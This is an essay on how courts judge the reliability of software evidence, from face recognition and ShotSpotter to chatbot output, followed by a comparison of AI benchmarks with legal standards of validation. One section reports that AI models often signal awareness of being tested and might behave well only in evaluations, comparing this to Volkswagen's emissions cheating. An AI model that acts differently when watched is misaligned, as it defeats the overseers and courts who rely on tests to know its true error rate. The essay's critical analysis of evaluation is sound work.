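Laboratories had tested DNA programs for years before most judges examined them. Other software has reached court after only a few tests, or after tests that nobody outside the company that made it has seen. Judges who exclude such a tool's output usually find that the proponent could not show how often the tool is wrong, or could not show that it works under the conditions of the case. They seldom find that the output itself was wrong.

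### Face recognition

A face recognition search begins with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. The program converts the face into a set of measurements, scores how closely they match those of each face in a database, and lists the highest-scoring candidates in order. An analyst then decides which candidate, if any, to pass on to the detectives.

The output is therefore a list of people who look similar. Michael King, a biometrics expert, told New Jersey's highest court that the scores depend on the algorithm and are not a statistical degree of confidence in the usual sense. A score of 95 does not mean a 95% chance that the two pictures show the same person.

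NIST, which reviewed DNA software, also tests face recognition programs. In 2018 the best one missed the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photos, compared with 4% four years earlier. In 2019 NIST reported that many programs, when comparing two photos, wrongly matched Asian and Black faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some of the most accurate programs for searching a database showed no detectable difference.

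The 0.2% figure applies to good photographs, such as mugshots, of people who were in the database. A robber on a security video may be wearing a hat, looking away from the camera and lit from above, and he may not be in the database. NIST's test also does not include the choices of the analyst, who picks the frame, may adjust the lighting or even the facial expression, and decides which candidate looks like a match.

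The number of false matches also depends on the size of the database. If police search 1,000,000 faces with a program whose false positive rate is 1 in 100,000 comparisons, they should expect about 10 false matches. With 10,000,000 faces, they should expect about 100. If the robber is in the database and the program finds him, his name will be on the list with the false matches. Otherwise, everyone on the list is innocent. The detectives can't tell from the list which has happened.

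The program picked these false matches because they resemble the robber more closely than almost anyone else in the database, so a witness who sees one of their photographs may well choose it.

Police searches may also be less strict than this example. King explained that agencies sometimes set a low threshold so that the list of candidates is always full. The program then returns, say, ten people even if none looks much like the person in the picture.

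The New Jersey Appellate Division issued the first important American ruling on access to this information in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). In November 2019 a man robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey, hit an employee with a pistol and escaped with $8,950. Detectives sent a still from the security video to a state intelligence centre. An investigator there found no matches but offered to try again with a better image.

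Instead, the detectives sent all their footage to the New York Police Department. A detective there chose a different still, searched with it, and offered Arteaga as a "possible match". Two employees then picked his photograph from sets of six, although one had not been in the shop during the robbery.

The defence asked for thirteen items, including the program's name and version, its error rates, its source code, the edits to the probe image and the analyst's qualifications. Prosecutors supplied two, covering the candidate lists and the images compared. Many of the results contained two separate lists for the same probe image, which suggested that the analyst had used more than one database or program, but the defence could not tell which.

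The trial judge refused to order disclosure of the other eleven items because prosecutors planned to rely on the two witnesses, not the software. The Appellate Division, which had decided *Pickett* two years earlier, reversed that decision. No New Jersey court had found face recognition reliable, and an error in the software might clear Arteaga. If the software had put the wrong man in the set of photographs, the witnesses could not have picked the right one. But the judges refused to exclude the identifications because they saw no substantial likelihood that the way police showed the photographs had led the witnesses to the wrong man.

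Arteaga gained little from the ruling. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because police in another state had made the match. By then he had been in jail for nearly four years, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children. No court ever examined the match. Lerer, the public defender who had argued his appeal, said prosecutors in other cases were still telling defence lawyers to obtain the information themselves.

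The New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the ruling in June 2026. Its decision, *State v. Tybear Miles*, concerns a fatal shooting in Jersey City. An informant watched video recorded two blocks away, recognized a man he knew as "Fat Daddy", and gave police the man's Instagram name. Police ran the profile photograph through a face recognition program. One search ranked Miles eighth out of ten candidates, and another returned five images of him as its top five results.

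The justices unanimously declined to give every defendant the thirteen items automatically. The state had to disclose which tools it used, including the maker, version, performance figures, database and operator. It also had to disclose how it used them, including the probe image, any edits and the candidates. The justices said this would be the minimum for a fair trial in most cases. To get source code and other trade secrets, Miles would have to show a particularized need, as in *Pickett*, and his lawyer had told the justices, "I don't know how helpful it will be in my case."

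That limit is sensible, because the settings, databases and images are more likely than the code to explain why Miles ranked eighth in one search and first in another. The ruling does less to help Miles learn the error rate, because the state can only disclose tests that exist. If nobody has tested the program on the kind of image police used, he could receive every document on the list and still not know how often such searches produce wrong matches.

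### Why a match used as a lead escapes review

Most arguments over face recognition have been about disclosure, not admissibility. Prosecutors rarely need to prove that a match is reliable, because they don't show it to the jury. In *Miles*, the prosecutors called the search an "investigatory tool".

The Ohio Court of Appeals decided *State v. Tolbert* in 2025. The case began in February 2024, when a street camera in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another in the back. Six days later, detectives watching live video saw someone with a similar build, hairstyle and walk near the same building. They sent images of him to a regional police intelligence centre, which used Clearview AI's face recognition program and gave the detectives Qeyeon Tolbert's name.

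The report warned that its results were only leads and that nobody should use them in "any court filing". A detective then applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's flat. He told the judge that police had "received an identification" through the centre and did not mention face recognition. Officers found a 9 mm pistol and a black Adidas tracksuit like the one in the video.

Tolbert asked for a *Daubert* hearing on the technology but did not get one, because the state said it would not use the match at trial. The trial judge suppressed the evidence from the search, but the appeals court reversed. It held that the judge had not decided whether the detective's statement was false or misleading, and sent the case back.

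By April 2026 the case was on appeal again. In the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), civil liberties groups argued that the search had returned several people, so calling the result an identification had misled the judge who issued the warrant.

*Witness-Washing* (2025), a *Denver Law Review* article, opens with a passage from *Geiger v. State* that states the usual view. According to the passage, reliability "does not matter" because the computer's identification is not itself evidence and only puts the investigator on the right track.

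This makes some sense. Police often follow anonymous tips without anyone asking for the tipster's error rate. If a lead takes them to a pistol that a laboratory then matches to the bullets, the case against the suspect no longer depends on the lead.

The argument is much weaker when the lead produces an eyewitness identification, which is not independent of the software that chose the photograph.

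New Jersey judges had already rejected a similar argument in *Ghigliotty*, the bullet-imaging case. The state's expert said he based his final conclusion on an ordinary microscope examination. But he had been unable to reach a conclusion until he used the new imaging system, so the court required a hearing on the system's reliability. By the same reasoning, a judge could ask for proof that face recognition is reliable whenever it shaped the evidence the jury will hear. The judges in *Arteaga* cited *Ghigliotty* but ordered only disclosure.

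Courts have sometimes penalized prosecutors for failing to disclose a face recognition search. An appeal court overturned a robbery conviction in Montgomery County for this reason, according to Berman's *Criminal Conviction Reversed After State Failed to Timely & Fully Disclose*. In June 2025 a New York City judge dismissed a case in which investigators had used unauthorized face recognition and failed to pursue and disclose relevant records, according to internetcases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case*. These rulings encourage prosecutors to disclose searches, but they do not settle whether the technology works.

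The ACLU counts at least 14 wrongful arrests in which police relied on a mistaken face recognition match. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many mistakes went unnoticed.

Some experts think face recognition is ready for court. Manjeet Rege testified at a hearing in Ramsey County, Minnesota, on whether to admit face recognition evidence. In *Why Facial Recognition Deserves a Role in Criminal Investigations*, he argues that the technology is past its experimental phase, although he sees it as an investigative tool and not "a smoking gun". He may be right about the best programs in good conditions, but the party offering the evidence would still have to show that the image, settings and analyst in the particular case came close to those conditions.

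### Gunshot location

ShotSpotter uses microphones on poles to detect loud bangs, and works out where a shot came from by comparing when the sound reached each microphone. Staff at its maker, SoundThinking, review the computer's result and send police an alert within about 60 seconds. The company can later produce a detailed report for court, but Mazzone (2025) notes in *When Technology Testifies* that these reports do not distinguish the computer's analysis from the staff's.

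Manual processing can change the reported location of gunshots. In *Commonwealth v. Rios* (2025), a murder case from Springfield, Massachusetts, the automatic report placed five shots roughly 200 to 300 yards from where police had found the body. After police asked for a detailed report, a SoundThinking employee reprocessed the data by hand and placed the same shots at the exact address.

This may have been a genuine correction, but the employee admitted that he had undocumented discussions with the police before settling on a location. He also testified that he selected some of the data and ran it through a process he would not disclose.

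The company had advertised that it could accurately capture 85% of detectable gunfire within a set distance. The employee conceded under cross-examination that this "guarantee" was only a general policy statement.

Even if the figure were correct, a jury would still need to know how often the system mistakes a firework for a shot, which the figure doesn't measure because it covers only real gunfire. The jury would also need to know whether manual reprocessing makes a location more accurate or merely moves it closer to what the police already believe, and a figure for the whole system can't show that. The company could test the reprocessing by firing shots at known places and asking staff to locate them without hints. In a California trial, one of its managers testified that no outsider had validated the reprocessing or the system's overall ability to detect gunshots.

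Rios still lost his appeal. The trial judge had let the employee testify before the jury, and the state's highest court held that the defence lawyer's cross-examination had exposed the weaknesses. A witness had also recorded Rios saying that he shot the victim five times. Because the conviction did not depend on ShotSpotter, the decision is poor authority for the system's accuracy.

A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *People v. Hardy* (2021), where the evidence mattered more. Prosecutors had to prove that Hardy fired a semi-automatic weapon, but the officers who saw the shooting could not identify the gun. The strongest evidence that it was semi-automatic was a ShotSpotter recording of seven sounds in quick succession. The trial judge admitted the recording without expert testimony on matters such as the margin of error, and the appeals court reversed the conviction.

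Other courts have required less. In *J.A.R. v. State* (2023), a Florida court accepted the recording after hearing from a company witness who had testified about the technology 70 times. In *State v. Thornton* (2020), a Louisiana court let an investigator with no expertise describe the results, because the results only supported other evidence.

Pennsylvania's highest court went further in *Commonwealth v. Weeden* (2023). It upheld the use of a ShotSpotter report to show the time, place and number of shots, although the only witness was a detective who had no training on the system and had not worked on the report. The defendant argued that he should be able to cross-examine SoundThinking's staff because they could alter such reports. The majority thought the staff's involvement too slight to make the report a human statement. This is the weakest point in the ruling, because courts that exempt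 machine output from hearsay law on the ground that no person made the statement should first find out what the people involved did.

Mazzone finds that judges are more willing to admit ShotSpotter evidence when it only supports other evidence. But a ShotSpotter location adds little support to a witness's testimony if nobody has shown that the location is reliable, and jurors may not realize this.

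The MacArthur Justice Center's *Commonwealth v Ford Amicus Brief* (2021) argued that an alert from ShotSpotter should not justify a police stop, because nobody had tested the system for reliability. In *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, Clark and Dooher, who both work for SoundThinking, treat a June 2025 federal appeals ruling as a vindication of the technology. But that ruling came in a civil rights suit over a police shooting in Rochester, New York, and it cannot replace a validation study.

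### Phone location history and Cybercheck

In the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Victor Arrington* (2024), prosecutors wanted to use a record that Arrington's iPhone had created automatically. Three people had broken into a Boston home in March 2015, killed one resident and shot another. One of the three agreed to testify against Arrington, and prosecutors wanted to confirm his account with the phone record.

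The phone kept a list of "frequent locations". Apple's algorithm combined signals from GPS satellites, Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth and phone masts, and recorded each visit as a point with a circle around it, along with estimated times of arrival and departure. One circle for the morning of the murder had a radius of 43 metres and included the victims' home. According to the record, the phone was inside that circle from 10:36 to 11:22. Video showed three people leaving the house at 11:20.

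A crime analyst from the prosecutor's office tested whether such records were accurate. He took an iPhone to five places in Boston and ran twelve experiments, most of them in the two weeks before the hearing. His phone was a different model from Arrington's and ran a later version of the operating system. He conceded that the algorithms probably differed but thought the differences were not significant. He did not know how the algorithm weighed the signals, how it set the size of a circle, or what the "confidence level" attached to some locations meant.

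The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the Supreme Judicial Court upheld his ruling. Prosecutors had argued that GPS and the other sources were reliable, so a record built from them must be reliable too. The justices replied that reliable inputs do not guarantee a reliable output. This matters for any software that combines data from several sources, because the program may combine them incorrectly.

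They also found too little testing. Even if all twelve experiments had succeeded, so few would be consistent with an error rate above 20%.

Prosecutors did have some evidence from Arrington's own phone, which listed 345 visits. For five locations, they could compare the record with photographs or Wi-Fi connections. This was a good check because it tested the actual device, but two photographs from a shopping centre's garage appeared to come from 272 feet outside the circle. The analyst explained that the phone had visited that location fourteen times, so the circle might have moved. If a circle can move after the visit it records, that is also a reason to doubt the one around the victims' home.

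The justices decided only whether the trial judge had acted reasonably on the evidence before him, so the ruling doesn't establish that phone location history is unreliable. Another prosecutor could run several hundred tests on the right phone model and operating system, report how often the phone was actually inside the circle, and get a different ruling without seeing Apple's code.

Cybercheck, a program from the Canadian company Global Intelligence, searches public online data and reports whether a person's devices were near a crime scene. Its founder, Adam Mosher, said it was more than 90% accurate, NBC News reported in 2024. When an Ohio court asked how it worked, he refused to disclose the method, and the judge excluded the analysis. A New York judge also barred Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted.

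A claim of 90% accuracy means little unless someone can say which cases the company tested and how it knew the true answers. Arrington's prosecutors at least had a phone that an analyst could carry to a known address as a test.

### Enhanced video

In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a murder defendant offered AI-enhanced video as evidence. Joshua Puloka faced trial for killing three people outside a bar near Seattle in 2021. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The original video was already in evidence, but it was blurred and had little detail. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes how a defence expert tried to make it clearer with an AI editing tool from Topaz Labs.

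Ordinary editing can brighten or enlarge a picture, but it can't recover detail that the camera never recorded. An AI tool can fill in missing detail by predicting what it looked like, based on other videos, so the result may look sharper and still be wrong. If a blurred hand in the original could have held either a phone or a gun, the program might draw one of them clearly, and the jury would no longer see that the original was ambiguous.

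The judge held a *Frye* hearing. The relevant specialists, forensic video analysts, had not accepted the Topaz tool, according to Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?*. The defence could present only the popularity of Topaz's tools with film-makers as general acceptance. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video* reports testimony that the AI had created a fake video that nobody could analyze forensically. The judge excluded the enhanced version on March 29, 2024, the date given in Criminal Legal News' *When AI Invents the Pixels*, and both sides used the original.

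The judge's choice of specialists decided the outcome, and it was a good choice because a court needs an accurate picture, even if a convincing one is enough for a film-maker. Topaz Labs strongly recommends against using its AI for forensic or legal work.

Washington law required the general acceptance test, though it was the wrong way to find out whether the enhancement was accurate. An expert could easily test accuracy directly by taking sharp videos of people holding various objects, blurring them to match the bystander's recording, enhancing them with the same settings, and counting how often the result showed something that was not in the original sharp video. Under *Daubert*, good results would give the proponent a serious argument for admission even if few analysts had adopted the tool.

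### Chatbot answers

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust in Saratoga County, New York, an expert calculated how much the trust had lost because the trustee kept a property in the Bahamas. He had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations, but could not remember what he had asked Copilot, which sources it had used, or how it had reached its answer.

The judge tested Copilot himself by asking it, on three court computers, what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63, and slightly more than $951,000. The differences were small, but the same calculation should have given the same answer each time. When he asked whether Copilot was reliable, the output recommended having experts verify its calculations before anyone used them in court.

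The judge rejected the expert's damages figures, which also had other faults. He held that lawyers in his court must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should hold a *Frye* hearing on such evidence.

His experiment fairly showed that the expert could not assume the program was consistent, but it could not establish whether the expert's figures were right, because nobody knew what the expert had typed. Copilot's reply about its own reliability was much weaker evidence than the experiment. A chatbot can describe itself modestly or confidently whether or not its arithmetic is correct, so a court should rely on tests instead.

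Rule 702 and its state equivalents require experts to show how they applied their method to the facts. The expert in *Weber* couldn't meet this basic requirement because he hadn't kept his prompt. He could have avoided the problem by doing the calculation in a spreadsheet, which anyone could check.

In a Texas case in September 2026, by contrast, the opposing lawyers did find the expert's prompt. Victims of an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory had sued several companies, including the manufacturer 3M. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, 3M's expert had typed, "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." The plaintiffs' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of his report.

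The percentage matters less than the prompt. An expert may reasonably use a chatbot to tidy his prose, and a court can still examine the reasoning. Here ChatGPT was given the conclusion and asked for an argument to support it. It could probably have produced a fluent answer whether 3M was blameless or entirely responsible. In the language of DNA evidence, the likelihood ratio of that answer is close to 1, so it supports neither side.

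An opponent could demonstrate this by asking the same chatbot to show that 3M was 100% at fault. If the second answer was just as persuasive, the jury would see that the first reflected the request.

### What was missing in each case

| Tool | Case | What the court did not have | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | *Arteaga* (New Jersey, 2023) | Proof that the search was reliable, and most details of how police ran it | Disclosure ordered, then a guilty plea |
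| Face recognition | *Miles* (New Jersey, 2026) | The identity of the program, and details of how police used it | Disclosure ordered, but not of source code |
| Face recognition | *Tolbert* (Ohio, 2025) | Any proof of reliability, because the state would not use the match at trial | No reliability hearing |
| ShotSpotter | *Hardy* (California, 2021) | Expert testimony on the margin of error | Conviction reversed |
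| ShotSpotter | *Rios* (Massachusetts, 2025) | An explanation of the manual reprocessing | Admitted, and conviction upheld |
| Cybercheck | Rulings in Ohio and New York | The method, or proof that it was reliable | Excluded |
| iPhone location history | *Arrington* (Massachusetts, 2024) | Enough tests, and an understanding of the algorithm | Excluded |
| AI-enhanced video | *Puloka* (Washington, 2024) | Acceptance by forensic video analysts | Excluded |
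| Copilot | *Weber* (New York, 2024) | The prompt, the sources and proof of reliability | Damages figures rejected |

These rulings are a poor guide to how often unreliable output affects a case. The US Supreme Court noted in 2012 that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. A defendant who pleads guilty usually gives up the chance to have a judge examine the software. Arteaga, for example, won his appeal but pleaded guilty before anyone tested the match.

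A defendant also has to know that police used the software. The ACLU cites a *Washington Post* investigation that obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations involving face recognition from police departments in 15 states. The newspaper found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants they had used it. Cases in which defendants weren't told would produce no ruling on face recognition even if they went to trial.

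The reported decisions therefore come mostly from defendants who learned that the software had been used, had a lawyer able to challenge it, and could wait. The decisions show how judges respond to requests for proof, but not how often the tools are wrong in unchallenged cases. Measuring that would require police departments to record every search and its outcome, including searches that led to the wrong person.

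## How current AI evaluations compare with what courts ask

The prosecutors who offered Cybercheck and iPhone location history had too few test results, but many are available for general-purpose AI models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. Within days of a release, the developer and many outsiders publish scores on dozens of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. Those scores may still do little to help a judge decide whether one particular answer is reliable.

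The committee's draft note to Rule 707 offers a yardstick. The rule may never take effect, but a judge applying Rule 702 to an expert who relied on AI would need much the same information. According to Furman, the committee expects judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the inputs are good enough, for example whether the training data represent the people involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case
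- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether they and the opponent have access to it
- whether the opponent knows enough about how and why it works, compared with what a human expert would have to disclose

Suppose police give a general-purpose AI model 20,000 messages from a seized phone and ask who sold the owner a gun. The model's answer is a contact saved as "T", and a prosecution expert wants to rely on it.

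### Representative inputs

Outsiders usually can't check whether a general model's training data represents the people in a case, because developers disclose little about the data. The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic project that scores developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was one of the subjects they disclosed least about.

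Testers can look for the effects of unrepresentative data directly, which makes access to the training data less important. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested five companies' speech-to-text programs on recorded interviews and found that they got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. The test required recordings and correct transcripts, but not the training data. Those programs are long out of date, but the same method would work on a current model.

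The leading tests of professional work don't help much with the phone messages, because their tasks come from well-paid office jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. The team chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and deliberately left out government. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. A model could do well on all of these and still misread short, misspelled messages full of local slang.

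### Validation in similar circumstances

Good results on difficult DNA mixtures give some confidence about easier ones, but general AI models are less predictable. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls their abilities "jagged", meaning that a model can match experts at one task and fall well behind them at another. He adds that the gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors.

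The research group Epoch AI found such a gap when it tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. But the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, so a judge who saw only the index would have missed the difference in how well they did this work.

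The result needs some caution because the test is small. October's version has 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so 17 points equals just under two more completed tasks.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores differ from performance at work. Test designers often aim to measure progress over earlier models, not to compare models with people. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train a model for the test. The second reason is a particular problem for evidence, because a question such as whether "T" sold the gun is hard to grade when nobody can be certain of the answer, as is the case in most real investigations.

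Other tests of the same two models produce different rankings:

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied | Roughly tied |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 65% | About 82% |
| GDPx | First overall | Behind Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% | No comparable score |

These results don't contradict each other, because each test measures something different. Even within one test, an overall score can hide how well a model does on the ability that matters. Kan and colleagues rank Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Lee found a similar pattern in the previous version in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That version scored 166 on Epoch's index, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, but 164 on software, against 167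 for Fable.

The difference between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is more troubling, because the model and the test were the same. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified both scores. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the score for Anthropic's model.

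The software that passes information to and from a model can account for a gap of this size. When the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same test, OpenAI had used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next, according to MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools. MindStudio says the adapter is arguably fair if OpenAI's products normally work that way, but objects that OpenAI compared the result with those of older models tested on less favourable terms.

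For a court, the more relevant score is the one from the setup that police used. If they put the messages into a product that discards the model's reasoning between steps, the 100% score is of very little use to the judge. Mercor's leaderboard shows the leading Claude models at maximum effort, a setting that gives a model more time to work on its answer. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic recommends medium effort for most tasks, so an officer who follows that advice is using a configuration that the leaderboard doesn't cover.

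An outdated test result can also make AI look less capable than it is. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI completes real freelance projects as well as a paid professional did. The best model's rate was 2.5% when the test first appeared and 15.8% by mid-2026, and Mowshowitz describes a further large gain for Fable 5.2. A defence expert who relied on the 2.5% figure now would be as wrong as a prosecution expert who relied on a test of a different task.

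### Models that can recognize a test

Validation assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. STRmix cannot tell a laboratory's practice mixture from a sample in a murder case. Volkswagen's diesel cars, however, detected emissions tests and behaved differently during them, so the results did not show what the cars emitted on the road.

Current AI models often produce text suggesting that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 produced text suggesting it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

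The figure is a serious problem for those evaluations, since a model might behave well only because it has detected the test. Its importance for evidence is less clear. The institute did not measure whether a model reads messages more accurately when it detects a test, and detecting one won't help a model interpret slang it can't otherwise understand. But a model might check its work more carefully, or admit uncertainty more often, when a question looks like part of an evaluation. If so, a validation study would understate the error rate in casework.

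Forensic laboratories have the same problem with human analysts, who usually know when they are taking a proficiency test. Some laboratories therefore slip test samples into ordinary casework. A judge should want to know whether the questions in an AI validation study looked like real ones.

### Faults in the tests themselves

A benchmark can give a wrong score even when its tasks resemble the work in question. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known test of AI programming, contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model writes a fix for each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI paid experienced programmers to check the problems in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page (2026).

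One fault was that many automatic tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its models often failed and found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). The share across the whole benchmark could be much lower, because OpenAI had picked the most suspicious problems. But even if the other 362 had no defects, about 16% of the benchmark would be defective.

The other fault was contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems or their solutions during training. This raises scores, while faulty grading lowers them, and the two effects may not cancel out. Contamination is especially misleading for courts because the messages on a newly seized phone will not normally be in any model's training data, so a model that did well by remembering test answers will lose that advantage in a real case.

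Programmers had checked this benchmark and thousands of researchers had used it, yet OpenAI took about a year and a half to stop relying on it because of these faults. Less popular tests receive less scrutiny. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch recently examined eight other benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to decide about four.

A more basic requirement is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Many were presented as measures of something broad, such as reasoning or safety, without an agreed definition of it. A lawyer who hears that a model scored 90% for "legal reasoning" should therefore ask to see some of the questions. If they are multiple-choice questions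 about contract law, the score is not evidence that the model can tell a gun sale from a joke about one.

Only 16% of the benchmarks in that review used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. An error rate reported without its uncertainty can mislead a judge. Mercor does publish margins of error. On its test of professional work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5%, each with a margin of nearly five points. A reader who saw only the scores might think the test had shown Sonnet to be the better model, but the two-point gap is smaller than either margin.

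### Records and reproducibility

Most AI models choose each word partly at random from a list of likely candidates, so the same question can produce different answers. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model three times on each of 21 programming tasks, for a total of 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 runs and passed 20 tasks at least once. It therefore failed one task all three times, and its other two failures were on tasks it passed in another run. Someone who ran each task only once could have recorded 18 to 20 successes.

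Turning off a model's deliberate randomness doesn't always make its answers repeatable. Horace He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, sent one model the same request 1,000 times with the randomness set to zero and got 80 different answers. A company's computers process many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the computers add numbers. Because they round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally that changes a word and the text that follows. When He altered the software so that group size no longer affected the calculation, all 1,000 answers were identical.

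Variation alone is no reason to exclude an output, since STRmix's results also vary slightly from run to run. In the phone case, an expert could repeat the question 100 times and report how often the answer was "T". The Copilot user in *Weber* could not do this because he had not kept his prompt. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though, since a model could misread the same message in the same way every time.

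Changes to the model itself are harder to deal with. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reports that accuracy in judging whether numbers were prime fell from 84% to 51% between two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. Half the numbers were prime, so giving the same answer every time would have scored about as well as the later version. OpenAI sold both versions as GPT-4, and a user who had validated the first might not have noticed the switch.

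A new version number doesn't reliably show how a model's performance has changed. On Epoch's work tasks in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%, according to Hong and colleagues. A month later, Anthropic's next version scored about 17 points higher, while OpenAI's still averaged 65%. Judges have already had to consider whether tests of one version of STRmix, a DNA analysis program, support the reliability of another, and general AI models change much faster.

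By the time of a trial, the tested version may no longer be available. Paul Caneiro's jury heard his case more than seven years after the deaths, and ChatGPT did not exist when the investigation began. Companies retire most models much sooner. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public for as long as the company exists. That would make it technically possible to rerun an old analysis, but the promise gives litigants no right to do so. Losing access is less of a risk with a model whose weights anyone can download, because police can keep their own copy.

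Even with the same weights, a model may not reproduce an answer, because companies add hidden instructions to what the user types. Mowshowitz links to a text of about 950,000 characters that a well-known tester presents as the instructions for Fable 5.2. An expert who reran the police's question without the hidden instructions would be testing a different system from the one the police used.

Courts can at least order companies to keep records. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records it would otherwise have deleted. But a defendant who learns about the AI analysis months after it was run may find the relevant records gone.

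### Independent evaluation and access

A defence expert can open an account and prompt most general AI models for a small fee. This is the simplest form of access, yet defendants have spent years litigating to run some DNA programs on terms their experts would accept.

This access has produced much independent testing, which is useful because developers choose comparisons that suit them. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, OpenAI's own charts showed Astra ahead almost everywhere, while the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's model first on its two main indices. Neither company had compared its new model with the other's, because the rival model did not exist when each ran its tests.

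Testing an AI system through an ordinary account has limits. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, warned that companies' terms of use could discourage researchers from looking for faults, because a company might suspend their accounts. An ordinary account also doesn't let outsiders inspect the weights or the training data, which requires the developer's cooperation.

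In 2026, Anthropic cooperated unusually closely with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models were improving has no direct bearing on whether a model's output is fit for a jury, but METR reported it in a form that a court would find useful. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A judge could see from that range how much the answer depended on METR's choices, which few forensic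 reports disclose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out information that could help other developers move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

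That arrangement is sensible for informing the public, which would otherwise have learned much less, but it would not be enough for a trial. An expert who told a jury that the best evidence was confidential would be asking jurors to trust the expert instead of the evidence, and under Rule 705 a judge can order an expert to disclose the facts behind an opinion. A protective order like those in the source code cases would suit a court better.

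The public and private versions of a developer's report can also differ. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic wrote in August about how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The statements are consistent, but the private one conveys far more doubt. A party that receives only a developer's public report should ask whether a fuller one exists.

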